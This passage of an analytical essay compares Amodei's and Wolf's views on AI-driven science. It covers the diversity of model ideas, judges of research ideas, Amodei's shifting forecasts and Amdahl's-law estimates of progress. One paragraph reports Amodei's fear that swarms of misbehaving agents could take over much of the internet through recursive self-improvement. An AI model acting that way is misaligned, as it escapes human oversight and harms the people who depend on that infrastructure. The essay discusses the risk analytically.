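Even in mathematics, a correct proof may not be new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős problems. Experts then evaluated the results and counted 13 conjectures as settled, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature, so only five of the solutions seemed to be new. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), another Erdős problem turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International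 Mathematical Olympiad.

For checking to be easy, somebody must also have stated the problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that it measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. It quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) much harder than proving them. The reply to Wolf is therefore more convincing for new answers to set questions than for new questions, which he cares about most.

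### How much the copies' ideas differ

The arithmetic holds only if the million ideas are all different. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so their outputs differ only because of the text each copy is given and the random choice of words. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of outputs further.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are. They gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, so that answers with the same meaning score close to 1 and unrelated answers score close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so mixing models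 from several companies may add less variety than it seems to.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that these scores exaggerate the problem, because two answers to the same request are bound to share a topic and a style. When the team compared only answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was still about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remained.

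In their own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had a reliable sample of human answers to show whether the models were more repetitive than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Research ideas provide more direct evidence. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used the same strategy as the reply to Wolf, generating many ideas because they expected only a few to be good. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics and told it not to repeat earlier ones. Only about 200 ideas per topic were distinct, and that number levelled off as the model generated more. They treated any two ideas with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates,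 so they may have discarded some that were different.

If the share of distinct ideas stayed at 5%, a million ideas would include 50,000 distinct ones. If one in every 100,000 distinct ideas were a breakthrough, the chance of finding at least one would be about 39%. If the number of distinct ideas stayed at 200, the chance would be 0.2%.

The copies could avoid much of this repetition by working on different topics. Two hundred distinct ideas on each of 5,000 topics would again make a million different ideas. Science has more than enough topics, but somebody has to choose them, and Wolf could say that choosing well is the rare skill he means.

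Models also propose less varied kinds of ideas than human researchers do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave those earlier papers to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to link separate pieces of work, compared with 12.1% of the ideas in the published papers. Human researchers more often started from something else, such as a missing explanation or a risk of failure.

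The models here proposed connections far more often than people did, although Wolf had complained that models didn't connect unrelated facts. The task probably encouraged this, because the prompt told the models to look for gaps across a handful of papers. The higher rate also doesn't show whether the connections were any good.

### Whether AI narrows science

If many scientists use similar models, whole fields might concentrate on the same problems. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They found about 311,000 that used AI and compared samples of these with samples of other papers. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

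Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which may explain the narrowing, since scientists with a powerful tool tend to choose problems that suit it.

Most of these papers used methods older than language models, and a narrowing of 4.63% is small. The study also left out mathematics and computer science, where models have been most successful. Amodei could add that his virtual biologist would collect new data instead of working in areas where data already exist.

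*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers that use AI tend to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how the researchers use it. This more favourable finding is compatible with the earlier one, because each paper can be more original than average even if the papers as a group are similar to one another.

### Ways to get more varied ideas

The easiest way to get more variety is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they asked it to work out what most models would write and do something else. Both prompts made the wording of the answers much more varied. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers also fell, from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common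 ideas that would give the same variety) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

Developers can also make a model's choice of words more random. In *Artificial Iconoclasts*, the technology writer Siegler wondered whether models might even need their hallucinations (confident false statements) to think. Randomness produces unusual ideas, but Jiang and colleagues note that too much tends to make the text incoherent. If added randomness doubled the number of distinct ideas but made each a tenth as likely to be good, there would be fewer breakthroughs, and each would take about ten times as many tests.

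A more promising method is evolutionary search, in which a model builds on the ideas that did best, much as FunSearch did with cap sets. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written ideas for AI research into code, runs the experiments and reports the scores. In each round, a model wrote 50 or 80 ideas. After seeing the results, it wrote more. Some combined earlier successes, and others had to be completely new.

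They tried this on two tasks. The first was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. Search raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The second was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human experts had already reduced it to 2.1 minutes.

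Search clearly did better than generating the same number of ideas separately. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while the other two models stopped improving early. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with the experimental results as the reward. The average idea improved, but the best idea, which matters much more for breakthroughs, didn't, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to carry out.

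### Choosing which ideas to test

When tests are expensive, success depends mostly on choosing which ideas to test, and first impressions are a poor guide. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) report that after researchers carried out AI and human ideas, the AI ideas' average overall score fell from 5.4 to 3.4 out of 10, and the human ideas' from 4.6 to 4.0. With only 43 ideas, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' larger fall probably wasn't. The AI ideas that had most excited reviewers beforehand even tended to turn out less exciting than the others.

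Models also judged ideas poorly in the 2024 study. Si and colleagues asked several of them to tell the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter, as ranked by human reviewers. The best model agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so a model had little consensus to match.

Language models judge research ideas better after training on actual results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of published ideas for the same goal in AI research and recorded which had done better on benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while untrained models did about as well as guessing. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right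 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. That comparison is encouraging, but the sample is very small. On unpublished ideas, the model was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models, which would make it cheaper to filter ideas this way.

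Benchmark results are available only in some fields, so other researchers have used citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to pick the more cited paper in each pair. It was right 82.7% of the time, and 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so the newest general models may already have much of this ability.

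An accuracy of 83% is not close to what the arithmetic requires. Suppose a judge gives each idea a score, and the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of the same width. A judge that ranked 83% of pairs correctly and let through 1% of the bad ideas would keep only about 16% of the good ones. Researchers would then need about 6,200 tests for each success, which is still far fewer than the 100,000 they would need with no filter. To keep 90% of the good ideas, with the same 1% of bad ideas getting through, the judge would have to rank about 99.5% of pairs correctly.

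A trained judge can also help a model write better ideas. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) rewarded a model for ideas that a second model predicted would be highly cited. The first model's ideas then had a higher estimated impact, but nobody carried them out, and the 2025 study shows how much carrying out an idea can change its assessment.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) says the field lacks clear signals for teaching and measuring taste. Citations are a poor substitute because they show what other scientists found useful or interesting, and those scientists share the opinions that Wolf wants models to question. A paper that overturns those opinions may become highly cited over several decades, but developers can't wait that long for training data. A judge trained on the citations of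 the 1870s, for example, would have learned to pass over work like Mendel's.

A filter of this kind could be worse than none. If it kept 1% of ordinary ideas but only 0.5% of revolutionary ones, because those look wrong to most experts, then finding each revolution would take twice as many tests as choosing ideas at random. Adding more copies wouldn't help, because the filter would still reject the ideas Wolf has in mind.

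## What each side implies about dates

Amodei has said several times when he thinks powerful AI will probably arrive, and those forecasts can turn out wrong when the dates pass. Wolf's essay gives no date because he makes a conditional claim, that models won't bring scientific revolutions unless developers change how they train them. That claim could hold for a century or stop mattering next year, depending on how long developers keep their current training methods.

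### Amodei's forecasts since 2024

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the medical advances he listed would happen 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. This allows about two years for powerful AI to arrive, then the 5 to 10 years of compressed progress.

Anthropic made a firmer prediction in March 2025, in its recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan. As Patel quoted it in *We are near the end of the exponential*, the company expected AI systems to have "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come that early.

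In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". He saw a decent chance that it would come within two years and a very strong chance within the next few. One of his reasons was that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

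He gave Patel his clearest probabilities the following month, putting the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and the other half to his doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check. He also had a hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. These figures are loose, since he later put the ten-year chance at 95 or 99% in the same conversation.

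The 90% and the 50% fit together well, though. If the yearly chance of arrival stays constant and the total reaches 50% after three years, then after ten years it reaches

1 − 0.5^(10/3) ≈ 90%

This works out at about a 21% chance in each year, as long as powerful AI hasn't already arrived.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. These laws describe how models improve steadily as developers train them with more computing power. That timeline moved the expected arrival of powerful AI to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

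Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he believed AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. That again means 2031 to 2036, but he was now counting from the day he wrote, whereas in 2024 he had counted from the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI arrived in September 2028, his 2024 estimate would mean 2033 to 2038. He may have thought powerful AI was almost here, or he may just have been less careful in an opening paragraph.

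Amodei made his boldest statement in a video for investors on November 10. He said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. He was more cautious in the 2024 list, where he allowed that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He had an unusually strong reason to sound optimistic in the video, because Anthropic was about to sell some 801 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 to $63 billion.

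Regulation alone could take up most of that decade. In his June essay, Amodei says a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process. At that pace, if powerful AI arrived in mid-2028 and found a cure within six months, patients would get it around 2036 or 2037. He expects drugs that work very well to move faster, and he wants regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some tests. His November deadline therefore depends on reforms he has asked for but can't make himself.

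### What has come of the 2026 date

By late November 2026, nobody had shown a system that met all six of Amodei's conditions for powerful AI. Models had partly met the first and last conditions by proving famous theorems and working in groups of thousands. But on Anthropic's own research index, Claude wasn't yet choosing the problems. In February, Amodei had told Patel that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed, and added, "We don't have that now."

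If 2026 ends without powerful AI, that would hardly count against the original essay, since "as early as 2026" is compatible with any later year. It wouldn't be much evidence against the February probabilities either. A constant yearly chance of 21% gives only about an 18% chance of arrival between the interview and the end of 2026, so Amodei's figures made it likely that the year would end without powerful AI. However, he told Patel that his 2024 essay had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". That is firmer than what he wrote, and the 2026 prediction now looks wrong. Anthropic's window of late 2026 or early 2027 hasn't passed yet.

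Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has also kept moving later. Between October 2024 and June 2026, it went from the start of 2026 to about the middle of 2027. A sceptic could reasonably say that powerful AI is always a year or two away, though Amodei's confidence rose over the same period, from "could" to "likely". A receding date isn't necessarily a sign of bad forecasting, either. Someone who thinks the chance is 21% every year will keep saying that there are even odds within three years until it arrives.

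The drawback is that it takes a long time to show that such a forecast is wrong. If there is no country of geniuses by February 2029, Amodei can say that he gave this a 50% chance. By his figures, its absence would not be a real surprise until 2036.

Patel treated Anthropic's spending as evidence of what Amodei really believes, and asked why the company wasn't buying as much computing power as possible if a country of geniuses was one to three years away. Amodei answered that data centres have to be ordered a year or two ahead, and that a company that committed to $1 trillion of computing a year could go bankrupt if the revenue came a year late. He was less sure how fast customers would pay than how fast the technology would improve. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take one to five years to follow, though he doubted it would take five. He still found it hard to imagine that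 the industry wouldn't reach trillions in revenue before 2030.

Patel thought this caution would suit someone who expected the trillions in about ten years. But someone who believed in even odds within three years would be cautious too, because no sensible person risks a company on a 50% chance. Anthropic was also still buying about as much computing as its largest competitors.

Since September, Amodei has also been trying to delay the event he forecasts. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since around the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He therefore wanted companies to slow down, and thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the danger. In November, Amodei (2026)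 went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement.

If governments adopt such limits, his forecast becomes conditional too. If powerful AI arrived in 2030 because the industry had slowed down, he could still have been right in 2026 about what was technically possible. But this would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary missed forecast, because nobody would know when powerful AI would have come without the limits.

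### Why Wolf's claim has no date

Wolf opens his essay by saying he is afraid AI won't give us a "compressed 21st century", which sounds like a forecast. He later makes the claim conditional on current trends and what developers reward, so it doesn't imply a date for breakthroughs unless we also know when those conditions will change.

Wolf's claim doesn't imply a date without a guess about how soon developers will find the new method. Suppose he is right that they need one, and suppose it works as soon as they find it. If the chance of finding it is 3% a year, the chance of having it within ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the yearly chance is 15%, it is about 80%. At 21% a year, someone who fully agreed with Wolf's essay would get Amodei's figure of 90%.

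New training methods can spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its training method. If someone found a way to reward models for good questions, Wolf's claim might stop being true of the leading models within a year.

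Finding such a method could still take a long time, because good questions are much harder to score than problems with known answers. Wolf doesn't say how hard he expects the search to be, but in the postscript to his essay he calls the design of a suitable test "an open question".

Amodei can offer dates partly because he doubts that a new method is necessary. He told Patel about a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, mainly the amount of computing, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a goal that can keep improving the model as training grows. He still believes this. He thinks today's two stages of training and a model's ability to learn from the text it has just been given may be enough for a country of geniuses, though he said he didn't know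 for sure.

If Amodei is right, he can extend the present trend to predict the year when AI will make scientific breakthroughs. Anyone who thinks AI needs an idea no one has had yet can't do that, because a trend doesn't show when someone will have it. Patel raised a similar worry, asking why there shouldn't be more missing pieces of human intelligence that people will notice only after solving the current ones. Amodei answered that many supposed barriers in machine learning had disappeared as models got bigger.

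### What other forecasts define

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this in 2025 as a system that can carry out larger research projects on its own. The date falls within Amodei's range, but it is a company target, and OpenAI hasn't said how likely it is to meet it. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target of an automated research intern by September 2026.

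OpenAI's March 2028 target concerns research on AI, where a computer can run most of the experiments, so OpenAI could reach it without speeding up studies of mice. OpenAI could also reach the target while people still choose the problems, as they did with the intern, so Wolf could accept the date without changing his position.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. Together, the experts' two figures give roughly a 40% chance by 2050, compared with Amodei's 90% by early 2036.

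Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The institute asked about AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Amodei requires something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, but only in most relevant fields. A system that made brilliant discoveries in biology but was a mediocre lawyer or therapist might meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI but not the institute's definition. A system could also be better than nine out of ten mathematicians in every respect without having any idea as original as the ones Wolf wants.

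Definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a system that fits Amodei's description would probably be good at most office jobs too. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to move the experts' date earlier, though Wolf distrusts evidence from benchmarks.

A forecast can also come true and still disappoint people. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within about three years it would be hard to tell an AI system from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that Amodei had been right, but he had assumed that such a system would be able to automate large parts of office work, and it couldn't. If somebody announces a "country of geniuses" in 2028, people may argue in the same way about whether it makes discoveries.

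### How much progress ten years would bring

Suppose that both men are partly right, and AI speeds up ordinary research tenfold but doesn't speed up breakthroughs at all. Suppose also that breakthroughs account for half of all progress, which is close to Amodei's estimate for biology. How many years of progress at the old pace would ten years then bring?

If ordinary research and breakthroughs simply add up, breakthroughs contribute 5 years of progress, as they would have anyway. Ordinary research contributes 50 instead of 5, for a total of 55 years.

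Progress speeds up much less if ordinary research has to wait for breakthroughs. Suppose a century of progress takes 50 years of finding breakthroughs and 50 years of following them up, one after the other. If AI cuts the follow-up work to 5 years but the search for breakthroughs still takes 50, the same progress takes 55 years. At that rate, ten years bring only about 18 years of progress. If AI sped up both kinds of work tenfold, ten years would bring 100 years of progress.

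With b as the share that belongs to breakthroughs, the formulas for the first two cases are

parts add up: 10 × [b + 10(1 − b)]

ordinary research waits: 10 / [b + (1 − b)/10]

The results depend heavily on b:

| Share that belongs to breakthroughs | The parts add up | Ordinary research waits | Both speed up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 years | 36 years | 100 years |
| 50% | 55 years | 18 years | 100 years |
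| 80% | 28 years | 12 years | 100 years |

The second formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. Amodei mentioned it to Patel when explaining why AI hadn't yet sped up his company's work by more than about 15 to 20%. Under this law, if breakthroughs take up half of research time and AI doesn't speed them up, ten years would bring at most 20 years of progress, even if ordinary research became infinitely fast.

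The figure of 55 years falls within Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100. If the parts of that figure can be added together, he could be wrong about AI making breakthroughs and still be right about the compressed century, at least at the low end of his range.

But Amodei's own argument suggests that they don't. He wrote that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. If so, and if Wolf is right that AI won't make those discoveries, the rest of medicine has to wait for people to make them, and the forecast drops from 55 years of progress to 18. Wolf gives ordinary research even less weight, calling everything apart from the breakthroughs "mostly noise". That would put the breakthroughs' share of progress near 100%, and ten years of research with AI would then bring little more than ten years of progress.

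Amodei points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, 18 years of progress would cut the death rate by about 30%, 55 years by 67%, and 100 years by 87%. The 95% cut he thinks possible would take about 148 years of progress. These estimates are rough, because part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, and a single very good treatment could beat the trend.

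The 18 years could be too low for the first decade. Scientists haven't finished following up past breakthroughs such as RNA interference, and AI that was good only at ordinary research could work through this backlog quickly. For a while, progress might look much as Amodei predicted. After that, the 18 years might be too high. Some scientists look for the next breakthrough while others are still following up the last one, so once the backlog was gone, faster follow-up would save no time. Progress would return to the pace at which people make breakthroughs.

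The assumption that AI doesn't speed up breakthroughs at all is probably too pessimistic, because much of the work that leads to a breakthrough is ordinary research, such as the DNA sequencing that Mojica relied on. If AI's help with such work doubled the rate at which people made breakthroughs, ten years would yield roughly 33 years of progress instead of 18, even if ordinary research still had to wait for breakthroughs. That is well short of Amodei's forecast, but it's a much bigger gain than making ordinary research infinitely fast.
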